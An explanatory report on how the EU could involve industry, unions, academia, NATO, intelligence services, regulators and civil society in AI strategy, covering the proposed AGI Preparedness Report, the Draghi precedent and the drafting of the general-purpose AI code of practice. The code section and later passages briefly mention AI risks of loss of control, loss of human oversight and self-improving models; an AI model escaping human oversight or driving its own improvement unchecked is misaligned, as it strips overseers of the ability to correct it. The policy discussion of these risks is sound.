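# Involving industry, labour, academia, NATO, intelligence services, sectoral regulators and civil society in a national or EU AI strategy

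## The groups, the forms of participation, and who decides what in the EU

A national AI strategy is a plan in which a government sets out what it wants from artificial intelligence, what it will spend and which rules it intends to make. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes similar plans for all 27 Member States. Usually one ministry or one Commission department drafts the plan, but it needs information and cooperation from others. Companies know what their next models can do, trade unions can help or hinder the introduction of AI at work, and intelligence services hold information about foreign programmes that an economics ministry does not have. Governments therefore involve outside groups through methods ranging from online questionnaires to briefings in secure rooms.

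*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It considers it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that it could affect economic, social, security and foreign policy at the same time. To prepare, the report calls for the "structured involvement" of seven groups besides the EU institutions and the Member States: companies, organised labour, academics, NATO and similar bodies, the intelligence and security services, sectoral regulators, and civil society. It does not specify what form the involvement should take, which depends on what each group can offer and who in the EU has the legal power to act on its advice.

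### The seven groups

| Group | What it knows | What it controls | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: firms that build, supply or use AI | What models can do, what they cost, where supply is short | Models, chips, data centres, investment | Owners and customers |
| Labour: trade unions | How AI changes jobs and workplaces | Collective agreements, strikes, workers' consent | Members |
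| Academia: universities and research institutes | Methods for testing claims about AI | Research and the training of specialists | Funders, universities and other researchers |
| NATO, the transatlantic military alliance | Military threats and the needs of allied forces | Joint defence planning and military standards | Its member governments |
| Intelligence services | Secret information about foreign states and groups | Who sees that information | National governments and their oversight bodies |
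| Sectoral regulators: supervisors of one field, such as banking, medicines or energy | How AI performs and fails in that field | Licences, inspections and penalties | Legislatures and courts |
| Civil society: non-profit bodies such as consumer or human-rights groups | Harm to people who have no seat at the table | Publicity, complaints and lawsuits | Members, boards and donors |

The boundaries between these groups are loose. Employers' organisations belong to industry, but in EU labour policy they are the trade unions' counterparts, and the treaties group the two together as the "social partners". Regulators and intelligence services are part of the state, but they count as outside groups here because they do not write the strategy and have legal duties of their own. NATO's members include the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, while four EU states are not members.

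The last column probably matters most to anyone designing a process. A company answers to its owners and a union to its members, and both may be right about the facts and still want something that suits nobody else. A strategy that relies too heavily on one of them risks capture, where a public process serves one participant's interest instead of the public's.

### How outsiders take part

The EU has established terms for the different forms of outside advice, and national governments use close equivalents. The seven forms below go roughly from the furthest from the decision to the closest.

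In a *public consultation* the authority publishes its plans or a questionnaire, and anyone may reply. Because nobody chooses the participants, some groups tend to be overrepresented. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) reports 288 replies to a consultation on the Commission's own law-making procedures: 100 from business associations, 22 from companies, 65 from NGOs, 12 from trade unions, and 11 from academic and research institutions. The same paper changes the rules for consultations. A questionnaire normally stays open for 12 weeks, but the Commission may now shorten this by up to six weeks when it runs other consultations on the same initiative. In cases of extreme urgency, a single Commissioner may waive the usual steps. Respondents get an automatic notice when the Commission publishes a summary of the replies, but the Commission does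 not promise individual answers. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, objected in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) that "urgency" could become a reason to skip consultation. This concern applies to AGI, where almost any measure could be presented as urgent.

An *expert group* is smaller and meets more than once. Under the European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), the Commission or one of its departments sets up the group, writes its mandate and picks the members, as a rule after a public call that stays open for at least four weeks. Some members are individuals, and those who sit in a personal capacity must declare their interests. Others are organisations, and trade unions, universities, consultancies and companies all have the same standing. Public authorities and international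 organisations can join without a call, so the rules would allow NATO a seat. The Commission must aim for a balance of expertise and interests, but only "as far as possible". The Simplification Platform, which the Commission announced in April 2026, is an expert group in which national and local authorities, social partners, businesses and civil society organisations will suggest how to make EU rules easier to apply. The Commission, when it had around 660 expert groups, told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, that it remains "fully independent" in how it assesses what experts tell it.

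In a *structured dialogue*, selected participants meet the politician in charge. The European Commission launched its "implementation dialogues" in spring 2025. Each Commissioner holds them twice a year to hear how EU rules work in practice, and the Commission chooses whom to invite and publishes the outcomes. The Commission's *Implementation Dialogues* lists 51 of them in 2025 with 1,049 participants, or about 20 per meeting. FASI's *Implementation dialogue with Startups, Scaleups and Ecosystem Stakeholders* describes one invitation-only meeting in April 2025 for founders and investors to discuss the building blocks of a forthcoming EU strategy.

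The Commission can exclude groups from its dialogues because it chooses whom to invite. In a February 2026 letter that Greenpeace (2026) published, NGOs complained to the Commission that it was sidelining organisations with long experience of the laws under discussion and that the dialogues seemed to serve particular sectors. The 2016 rules on open calls and balance probably offer these NGOs little help, since the rules exempt one-off meetings.

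A *standing advisory body* is established in law, and its members serve fixed terms. The EU's AI Act created one, the Advisory Forum, to advise the Commission and the AI Board, where Member States coordinate their work on the Act. The Commission says it selected 174 members from more than 700 applications, for two-year terms. Five bodies have permanent seats, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), membership must balance commercial against non-commercial interests, and small firms against large ones. The Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares requests for technical standards, but it does not have to follow the Forum's advice. On most other matters, the Forum gives an opinion when the Commission or the Board asks for one.

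The Forum still matters a good deal to campaigners. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, a civil society account, describes it as the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society in guiding how the Act works in practice, and reports that the selection ended nine months after the call closed. Purely technical advice comes from a separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced on the same day as the Forum.

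*Treaty-based social dialogue* is open only to trade unions and employers' organisations. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission must consult them twice before proposing a law on social policy, first on the direction of any EU action and then on its content. It need not adopt what they recommend. The two sides may then negotiate an agreement and ask the Council, the body of national ministers, to turn it into EU law. Rules on parental leave entered EU law this way in 1996. Unlike in an expert group, the organisations choose their own negotiators, and the Commission's expert-group rules exclude the social dialogue committees.

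In *co-drafting*, outsiders write or rewrite the text itself. The EU used this method for its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to write the code, and companies, academics and campaigners who had applied to take part commented on successive drafts. Participants could see from the next draft whether their comments had been taken up. Public authorities kept the power to approve the final text.

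The closest and least visible form of participation is *exchange under security clearance*. Only people whom an authority has vetted, and who need the information for their work, may see it. For example, a cybersecurity agency could brief a handful of cleared officials on a flaw in a widely used AI system. The holder of the information decides who receives it, and an authority warned in this way may be unable to show publicly that it took the warning into account. Ordinary advisory work can involve a milder version. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* (2020) required members of a group advising its industry department to keep professional secrecy and follow the rules on EU classified information.

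### Who proposes, who votes and who enforces

Taking part in EU policymaking is different from deciding. The European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government, sets the EU's direction but does not legislate. The Commission proposes laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council adopt most of them jointly, as the European Commission's *EU competences* explains. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The office shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities.

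These institutions can act only where they have competence, the legal power that the treaties give to the EU, leave to the Member States or divide between them. In a few fields, only the EU may legislate. In many more, the power is shared, and a Member State may legislate only to the extent that the EU has not. Article 4 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) lists the internal market, social policy and energy among the shared fields, and an AI strategy would draw on all three. In research, by contrast, the EU can run its own programmes without preventing Member States from running theirs. In education and vocational training, the EU may only support and coordinate what Member States do. It could pay to retrain workers displaced by AI, but it could not require the 27 Member States to harmonise their training laws.

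Where the EU can legislate, the Council usually votes by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. About 80 per cent of legislative work is decided this way, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*, and Negele and colleagues note that this includes AI regulation. A blocking minority needs at least four states, so the three largest cannot stop a law by themselves. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

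Some subjects need unanimity, which gives every government a veto. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists foreign and security policy (with narrow exceptions), the EU's long-term budget and sources of revenue, and the harmonisation of indirect taxes such as VAT. Common rules on income or company tax also need unanimity. An abstention does not block a measure, so a reluctant government can let it pass without voting for it. Parts of labour policy also require unanimity, including the protection of workers against dismissal, according to a European Commission factsheet. The EU could therefore regulate an AI tool that ranks job applicants by qualified majority, but a common rule on dismissing workers replaced by the tool would need unanimity.

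Negele and colleagues recall that Hungary used its veto to block an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, which delayed the money and forced the EU to improvise another way to raise it. They expect similar trouble over the budget and tax measures that more computing capacity in Europe would require. Clauses in the EU treaties could move parts of foreign policy, though not defence, to majority voting. According to the Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank, most Member States have opposed using them, partly because each fears losing its own veto.

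Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". No EU body can order a national intelligence service to investigate a question or hand over its findings. Article 4(3), however, obliges the Union and the Member States to assist each other in carrying out tasks that flow from the treaties. The Commission can cite this duty when it asks for help, but the argument is weak where the treaties leave the task to the Member States.

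### One strategy, three routes

Suppose that the Commission publishes an AI strategy with three measures in it: a safety rule, a tax incentive and an intelligence assessment.

The safety rule would oblige developers to let the AI Office test their most capable models before release. The Commission consults the public, perhaps asks the Advisory Forum for an opinion, and makes a proposal. Parliament and the Council amend and adopt it, and governments that lose the vote still have to apply the rule. Outside groups, such as companies and campaigners, can press their case at each stage, but whatever they persuade the Commission to write into its proposal is hard for others to undo, because ministers in the Council must be unanimous to change the proposal without the Commission's agreement.

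The tax incentive would lower income tax for AI researchers who move to Europe. Adopting it as a common EU rule would require the consent of all 27 governments, while Parliament would only give an opinion. Even a well-run consultation in Brussels would do little if one finance minister could not afford the tax cut. Member States could also act separately under their own tax laws. That would be quicker for the willing ones, but they would then compete with one another for the same few researchers.

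The intelligence assessment would estimate how close a rival state's laboratories are to AGI. Each government decides whether its intelligence service will work on the question and who may read the result, with no legislative proposal, vote by ministers or public say. It may well share the assessment with two or three trusted partners but not with the Commission. The strategy can invite governments to contribute but cannot require them to, so the Commission could draft the safety rule without information that some of the governments voting on it already have.

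## The proposed AGI Preparedness Report and the Draghi report it follows

When one government holds information that the Commission lacks, ordinary law-making offers no reliable way to share it. Negele and colleagues want one person to spend about six months bringing such information together. They propose that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on the report on EU competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, delivered in September 2024. Their call for structured involvement of outside groups is part of their case for this report.

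### What the proposal asks for

The report would answer three questions: how Europe can gain economically from AGI and stay sovereign, how it can prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability and security. Under these questions, Negele and colleagues list narrower choices, many of which need knowledge from outside the Commission. These include which uses of AI require full European control and which can rely on foreign suppliers, and what should trigger faster decision-making in the EU. The triggers they suggest include AI systems that can work by themselves on month-long tasks and evidence of widespread disruption in the labour market. AI companies would probably see such systems coming before anyone in Brussels did, and trade unions might notice job losses before they appear in official statistics.

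The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, and would report directly to the President. Negele and colleagues want this person to be free to write an independent analysis, with money for a small team and outside studies, and enough political backing to get quick answers from governments and others. The team would include AI researchers, economists, security experts and lawyers, some of them from the companies that build the most advanced models. The lead author could offer several times the normal EU salary to attract them. After six months, ideally, the lead author would present the report to the European Council at a dedicated event, so that governments could negotiate over it and endorse it.

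Trade unions, sectoral regulators and civil society are not on that list of team members, but would supply input as "external actors". Industry specialists would join the team, although the proposal would also shield the lead author from industry pressure. Someone on leave from an AI company may know things that no official knows, but may also want to return to the company. The team would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as those for people who sit on Commission expert groups in a personal capacity.

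### Why a report before policies

Negele and colleagues admit that a report may seem a slow way to respond to AI, which is developing quickly. They give three reasons for writing one before the EU adopts far-reaching policies.

The first is that mistakes could be expensive and hard to correct. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and power supply might seem essential today but prove wasteful if developers change how they build AI. If AGI arrives as soon as the authors think plausible, the EU may make only a few large decisions and have little time to revise them.

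The second reason is that AGI could affect more policy fields than any earlier technology. A large data centre programme, for instance, would affect energy prices, public budgets, defence and relations with the United States. Measures in one field can help or obstruct those in another, so they need to share assumptions about what AI will do and when. Negele and colleagues base their call for structured involvement of the seven groups on this point, along with their view that the EU should lead the work.

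The groups are included because the problem extends into their fields. This reason has more to do with knowledge and coordination than with consent, which affects how an author would involve them. An author who only needs information from a trade union can interview its economists for an afternoon, but one who needs the union's support has to show it a draft and leave time for objections.

The third reason is that technical details matter. Developers once improved models mainly by using more computing power to train them. They now also let finished models use more computing power when answering, which could change what a regulator should measure. Negele and colleagues therefore want advice from AI experts, including scientists and engineers at the leading companies. This gives industry and academia a second way to take part in the process, which the other groups don't have.

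The authors think the EU's existing strategies do not supply the shared assumptions. Several Commission departments and the Member States each run parts of these strategies, with limited coordination. The AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's broad programme for European AI, depends on separate initiatives for business adoption, data, investment and supercomputing, so a delay in one can hold up the others. The Commission planned a "Frontier AI Initiative" in its strategy for AI adoption, and in November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a different initiative with the same name.

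Negele and colleagues also doubt that European institutions follow the technology closely enough. The AI Office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half of the £100 million (about €113 million) the UK gave its AI Security Institute at its launch in 2023. That institute tests advanced models and advises the British government on their risks. Negele and colleagues gave these figures in December 2025, and they cover initial funding, not current spending. The British government pledged another £240 million in its 2025 spending review. The two bodies also have different jobs. The AI Office can require information from companies and enforce the law, but it has no mandate in defence or national security.

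### What has happened since

By the end of November 2026, there was no public sign that von der Leyen had commissioned the report. The authors presented their findings in a public webinar in January, and their project page still lists the report as a recommendation. Von der Leyen does not seem to reject the premise, as she said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. The Commission has since taken several separate steps on advanced AI, each with its own group of participants.

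In March 2026 the Commission invited applications for an expert forum on "frontier" AI (the most advanced models). According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to bring together experts in "frontier" AI* (2026), the forum would bring together European developers, investors, industrial companies and researchers to map existing efforts and look for bottlenecks. That description includes no trade unions, regulators or civil society organisations. In July the Commission adopted the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026), the plan consists mostly of recommendations, and Brussels meanwhile relies on negotiated access to American models.

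Von der Leyen went further in her annual address to the European Parliament in September. She warned about models that help build their own successors and said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. She also promised joint work with Canada, the UK and others on model testing and early warning. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) lists partnerships and a meeting as the steps against the hacking threat, and mentions no preparedness report. The heads of state and government still had no such report to work from when they held their first in-depth discussion of AI, which took place in Dublin in November according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

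Centre for Future Generations, one of the two organisations behind the proposal, has also published policy advice. Its *AI Preparedness* starts with more than 40 possible measures and keeps 20 that would be useful in all five of its scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement. The measures include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and a common framework for EU capital markets. This partly answers the proposal's first reason for waiting, because a measure that is useful in every scenario is less likely to be an expensive mistake. It leaves open who would agree to the measures. The think tank rates the political chances of the capital markets reform as low, and notes that neither the Commission nor the Member States could carry out all 20 alone.

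### The Draghi report as a model

Von der Leyen recruited Draghi herself. In *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen*, given at a conference a year after he delivered the report, she recalls that she telephoned him and that his one condition was that the report make a real difference. She says he did not want to write another academic paper, and that he and his team then spent "a full year" on the work. Negele and colleagues think that her direct backing and his past offices gave him access to heads of state and industry leaders and made his findings harder to dismiss.

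Draghi had a dedicated Commission team of 11 expert staff who knew the EU's economics, policies and institutions well. He also consulted prominent academics extensively, including Nobel laureates. Negele and colleagues mention no trade union, regulator or civil society organisation in their account of his method. He may still have heard from some of them, but a future author will find little guidance in the account on how to involve them.

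Greens/EFA (2026), the group of Green and regionalist parties in the European Parliament, hosts a letter to Draghi, von der Leyen and others complaining that recommendations in the Draghi report have been "ignored, wrongly interpreted and misused". Its signatories want a broader reading that includes green industry and the protection of workers. They object to how politicians have interpreted and used the report, not to Draghi's choice of whom to consult. Still, a record of what each group said would make a selective reading easier to challenge.

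An AGI report would be harder to write than Draghi's. The author would have half the time, and much of the team would come from outside the Commission, whereas Draghi's staff came from within it and knew how it worked. National governments also hold many of the powers that matter for AGI, in defence, intelligence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The author would have to say which actions need coordination in Brussels, which need national leadership, and how to keep the two levels from working against each other.

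### How much of Draghi's report the EU has carried out

The European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a think tank, tracks how many of Draghi's 383 recommendations the EU has adopted. After one year, it counted 43 (11.2 per cent) as fully implemented, 20.1 per cent as partly implemented and 46 per cent as in progress (Eunews, 2025). By July 2026, the fully implemented share had reached 15.7 per cent, or about 60 recommendations, and partly implemented ones brought the total to 41.3 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026). The fully implemented share rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or about two recommendations, between January and July.

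Other counts are higher, largely because they measure something else. *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026), by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, gives a rate of 30 per cent for more than 560 recommendations, having split Draghi's text more finely. It measures how far the EU has moved towards each recommendation and weights the results by complexity, so half-finished work can raise the score. The Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), which campaigns for a different European innovation policy, puts progress at 26 per cent, but only for 30 reforms of its own choosing. According to Alliancy's *Deux ans après le rapport Draghi, l'Europe bute encore* (2026), JEDI gives full marks only to reforms that are in force and have visible effects, and no reform has received them.

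The trackers also disagree about where the EU has made the most progress. According to EPIC's figures, reported in Realtid's *Två år efter Draghirapporten* (2026), full or partial implementation rose from 14.3 to 78.6 per cent in defence but stood at 21.7 per cent in energy, where only one of 83 measures was complete. JEDI ranks energy and raw materials first, at 35 per cent, and puts defence, space and AI at 25 per cent, according to Euronews' *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda new report shows* (2026). JEDI concludes that the EU moves faster when it feels threatened. EPIC's defence figures fit that view, but its energy figures do not, even though energy is also under pressure.

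JEDI's president, André Loesekrug-Pietri, concludes that Europe's problem is carrying things out, which more reports will not solve. This counts against the AGI proposal. Negele and colleagues knew the first-year figure when they wrote, but argue that a report can still change the debate by giving governments a common vocabulary and a benchmark, and by making it politically harder to do nothing. The Draghi report gives this some support, since several organisations still measure the EU against its list two years later, which is rare for an official report. But a benchmark helps less with AGI if the decisions have to be made within a few years.

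### Fitting the groups into 26 weeks

Six months is 26 weeks. The timetable below is an illustration, not part of the proposal. It assumes that the lead author and the team are in place on the first day and that each step starts when the previous one ends. Twelve weeks is the normal length of a public consultation under the Commission's 2026 rules. The other durations are assumptions, since vetting, analysis and writing times vary with the people and the subject.

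| Step | Weeks needed | Basis | Weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | 12 | Commission rules | 14 |
| Security clearances | 8 | Assumption | 6 |
| Analysis | 8 | Assumption | −2 |
| Drafting | 6 | Assumption | −8 |
| Translation into the EU's official languages | 3 | Assumption | −11 |

The steps add up to 37 weeks, which is 11 too many. Even with the six-week cut that the 2026 rules allow, they take 31 weeks, so some must overlap. The next table shows two ways to arrange them. One keeps the full consultation, while the other halves it and uses the time saved to let outside groups comment on a draft.

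| Step | Full consultation | Short consultation, then comments on a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questionnaire | Before week 1 | Weeks 1–2 |
| Public consultation | Weeks 1–12 | Weeks 3–8 |
| Security clearances | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 1–8 |
| Analysis | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 5–12 |
| Drafting | Weeks 17–22 | Weeks 13–18 |
| Comments on the draft, and revision | None | Weeks 19–22 |
| Translation | Weeks 23–25 | Weeks 23–25 |
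| Presentation to the European Council | Week 26 | Week 26 |

With a full consultation, someone has to write the questionnaire before the team starts work, and nobody outside the team sees the text until the author has finished it. A trade union could answer general questions about AI and jobs in the first month but could not respond to a specific recommendation, such as one on retraining. The only obvious way to make time for comments is to drop the translation, which would free three weeks but would disadvantage readers who do not work in English.

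The shorter consultation leaves time for a draft, but the analysts would have to start before their clearances arrive and before the consultation closes. They would work from public sources for the first month and add secret information and the public's replies later. If vetting took 16 weeks instead of eight, they would get the secret information with two weeks of drafting left. The author could avoid the delay by choosing analysts who already hold a clearance, but that would favour former officials over academics, union economists and company engineers.

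Both versions leave out the time needed to recruit specialists from AI companies, which could be months. They also leave out the four-week public call that would normally be needed before setting up a formal expert group in which unions, regulators and campaigners meet regularly. Neither includes visits to the 27 capitals, which would take more than five weeks at one working day each, though team members could divide the visits.

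The author could also skip the public consultation. The 2026 rules cover the Commission's own initiatives, and an independent report that proposes no law probably falls outside them. Hearings with selected groups might take three or four weeks. Six months seems feasible for something less ambitious. The EU's industrial AI envoy recently delivered a blueprint just under 26 weeks after his appointment, and StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri* calls its recommendations preliminary.

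### The case for speed and the case for breadth

The argument for a small, fast team is that AI can change substantially in a few months, while EU policy often takes years. A report that took a year to write might describe models that nobody uses any more. Negele and colleagues concede that even Draghi's report may be out of date in places, though it dealt with slower-moving matters such as energy markets and industrial investment.

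A small team can also write things that a large one would negotiate away. Negele and colleagues say that Europe cannot maximise innovation, minimise every risk, preserve complete privacy, keep full sovereignty and avoid heavy investment all at once. Each of the seven groups would probably agree in general but object to compromising on the item it cares about most. If all of them had to approve the text, the author might end up promising all five. The groups would have another chance to raise objections later, since any law based on the report would go through the usual consultation and then through Parliament and the Council.

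Supporters of broad involvement can reply that groups consulted later have less influence. Once heads of government have endorsed a report, a trade union can still influence the details of a law, but it will struggle to change the overall direction. Early involvement also brings in facts that a small team would not think to ask for. For example, a banking supervisor may know that several banks rely on the same AI supplier, which would matter for any plan that assumes continued access to foreign models.

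The Draghi report's record offers some support for broad involvement. Institut Montaigne found that about two-thirds of the implementation so far consists of actions the Commission could take alone. The EU has fully implemented only 3 per cent of the more ambitious reforms, which need both Parliament and the Member States. A report from a small team therefore seems to work best where the person who commissioned it can act on it alone. This is a serious limit for AGI, because many of the relevant powers are national.

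The 3 per cent figure does not show that wider consultation would have helped. Reforms that need Parliament and 27 governments are slower in any case, and two years is a short time for EU legislation. Banco de España's *The Draghi report, two years on* rates the political feasibility of Draghi's measures by the resistance in the Council, the voting rule and the pressure from lobbies. Talking to governments and interest groups early might help an author reduce the resistance, or at least learn where it lies, but it would not change a unanimity rule.

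On balance, the case for consulting widely is strongest for national governments, because they would have to carry out much of the plan and some of them could veto parts of it. Skipping them would save five weeks but could cause much longer delays afterwards. The case is weakest for the open questionnaire, which takes the most weeks and tends to attract groups that are already well organised. But dropping it would hurt trade unions and civil society organisations more than companies, since the proposal already places AI company staff inside the team. If the questionnaire is dropped, those groups need reserved hearings and a few weeks with the draft, which the author has to schedule before the work begins.

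## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: companies, academics and campaigners in one drafting process

Anyone writing an AGI report would have to give outside groups time to review a draft, and the EU has already done this on a large scale. Between November 2024 and March 2025, about 1,000 participants could comment on three drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. AI companies, academics, campaigners and copyright holders all had a formal place in the process, but they did not have equal access to the experts.

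The AI Act states the duties of model providers in general terms. Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm arising from those models' capabilities, but the Act does not list the tests they should run. The code fills in such details. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways.

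### Participants, working groups and chairs

The AI Office invited applications to take part in the drafting on 30 July 2024. The call was open to model providers, companies that build products on other firms' models, civil society organisations, copyright holders, academics and other independent experts. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that follows media law. The Office had also run a public consultation, which the European Commission says drew almost 430 submissions.

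The plenary had four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk: identifying and assessing it, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within companies. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from applicants for their expertise, experience and independence, while aiming for a mix of countries and genders. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on internal management.

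The chairs had a good deal of power. Participants did not vote on the text, so the chairs decided which requests to accept and how to settle requests that conflicted. The Commission and the Member States approved the code as adequate on 1 August 2025.

According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, participants could respond to the first draft by answering polls during a video meeting, asking to speak, sending in written questions or filling in a questionnaire. Only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting. If that limit held for all four groups in all three rounds, there were about 120 speaking slots for about 1,000 participants, so most could influence the code only in writing.

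### Four versions in eight months

| Version | Published | Time for written comments | Risks that every provider of an advanced model had to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
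| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | The same four, plus any other systemic risk the company identifies |

The European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft. The second draft was published three weeks after the deadline for comments, so the chairs would have had to process about 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text. They admitted in their opening statement that the short time had limited them mainly to clarifying and adding detail. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they said that they needed more time to consult and to confer among themselves.

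The AI Office had expected to present the final code in April 2025, and the AI Act required it to be ready by 2 May. The process paused after criticism of the third draft. MediaLaws mentions consultations with providers during the pause but none with other groups. The final code came out ten weeks after the deadline and three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. By then, participants had seen no new full draft for four months.

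### How discrimination left the list of systemic risks

The list of risks was one of the most contested parts of the code. Everyone involved had a stake in it because a company must analyse each listed risk for every advanced model, set a level it considers acceptable and show that the model stays below it.

Civil society groups wanted the code to require companies to assess the risk of discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and a model that many employers use could disadvantage the same applicants at all of them. Large AI companies wanted the code to follow a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk has to come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination also occurs with simple software and often depends on how an employer or bank uses the software, and the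 Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

The first two drafts included discrimination among the risks that companies had to consider, as the campaigners wanted. In the third, the chairs moved it to a second list of risks that companies could consider if they wished. Digital-rights groups protested, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission that making these risks optional was undemocratic.

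The final code is a compromise. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but companies must look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and treat any they find like the four compulsory ones. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. In practice, a company must always test whether its model helps people carry out cyberattacks, but it must test for discrimination only if it judges that risk to be systemic. The companies got most of what they wanted here, but the drafts don't show whose comments persuaded the chairs, and the legal argument for a narrow list was serious.

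After the first draft, the chairs also removed automated AI research from the list and treated it as a capability that could lead to other risks, such as loss of control. That choice looks more questionable now, since the EU's scientific advisers held a special meeting in October 2026 partly about AI systems that improve themselves.

Outside testing fared better in the final code, which requires independent external evaluators to test an advanced model in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for some years, because few organisations can do this work. The AI Office has since held a workshop on what evaluators need to know and how independent they must be, and published the European Commission's *Requirements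 for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Unequal access and the case for it

Model providers could talk directly to the chairs at their own workshops in each drafting round, and could also attend the working groups with everyone else. The European Commission says that the first draft drew on the public consultation and on one of these workshops, so the companies had discussed the code with the chairs before others had a text to comment on.

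Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They said that civil society participants were often reduced to voting for one another's questions on an online platform. Copyright holders objected mainly to the result. In July 2025, a coalition of organisations representing authors, publishers and others in the creative industries said that the final package did not address their main concerns about the use of their work to train AI, even though they had contributed in detail and in good faith throughout.

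The European Commission defended the workshops by saying that model providers are the code's main addressees under Article 56 of the AI Act. The article's wording supports this, since it allows the AI Office to invite providers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and others may "support the process". The inequality that campaigners complained about therefore came partly from the law itself. The chairs said they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible. With the third draft, they announced plans to invite civil society organisations and firms that build on other companies' models to further discussions, but by then the model providers had already had several rounds of talks.

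Meeting the companies separately made practical sense, because only they know how long a particular safety test takes, and they will not discuss trade secrets in front of 1,000 people. But the chairs could have asked about feasibility in private and still published what each company requested, with the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Outsiders could then have answered the companies' claims while the text could still be changed.

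Without such a record, people outside the process can only compare one draft with the next, and even those who think the chairs made good decisions cannot prove it. An organisation with a small staff must then choose between spending months on a process of uncertain value and staying away, as some Canadian groups later did from their government's AI consultation.

### Who signed and who refused

The companies complained that the code went too far. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the draft a step in the wrong direction. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay important parts of the AI Act for two years.

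Most of the large developers signed anyway. By 1 August 2025 the Commission listed 26 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, whose chief executive had just asked for the delay. Google's decision to sign suggests that some of the earlier criticism was a bargaining tactic, though the text had also changed since then.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright part an overreach. No large Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories.

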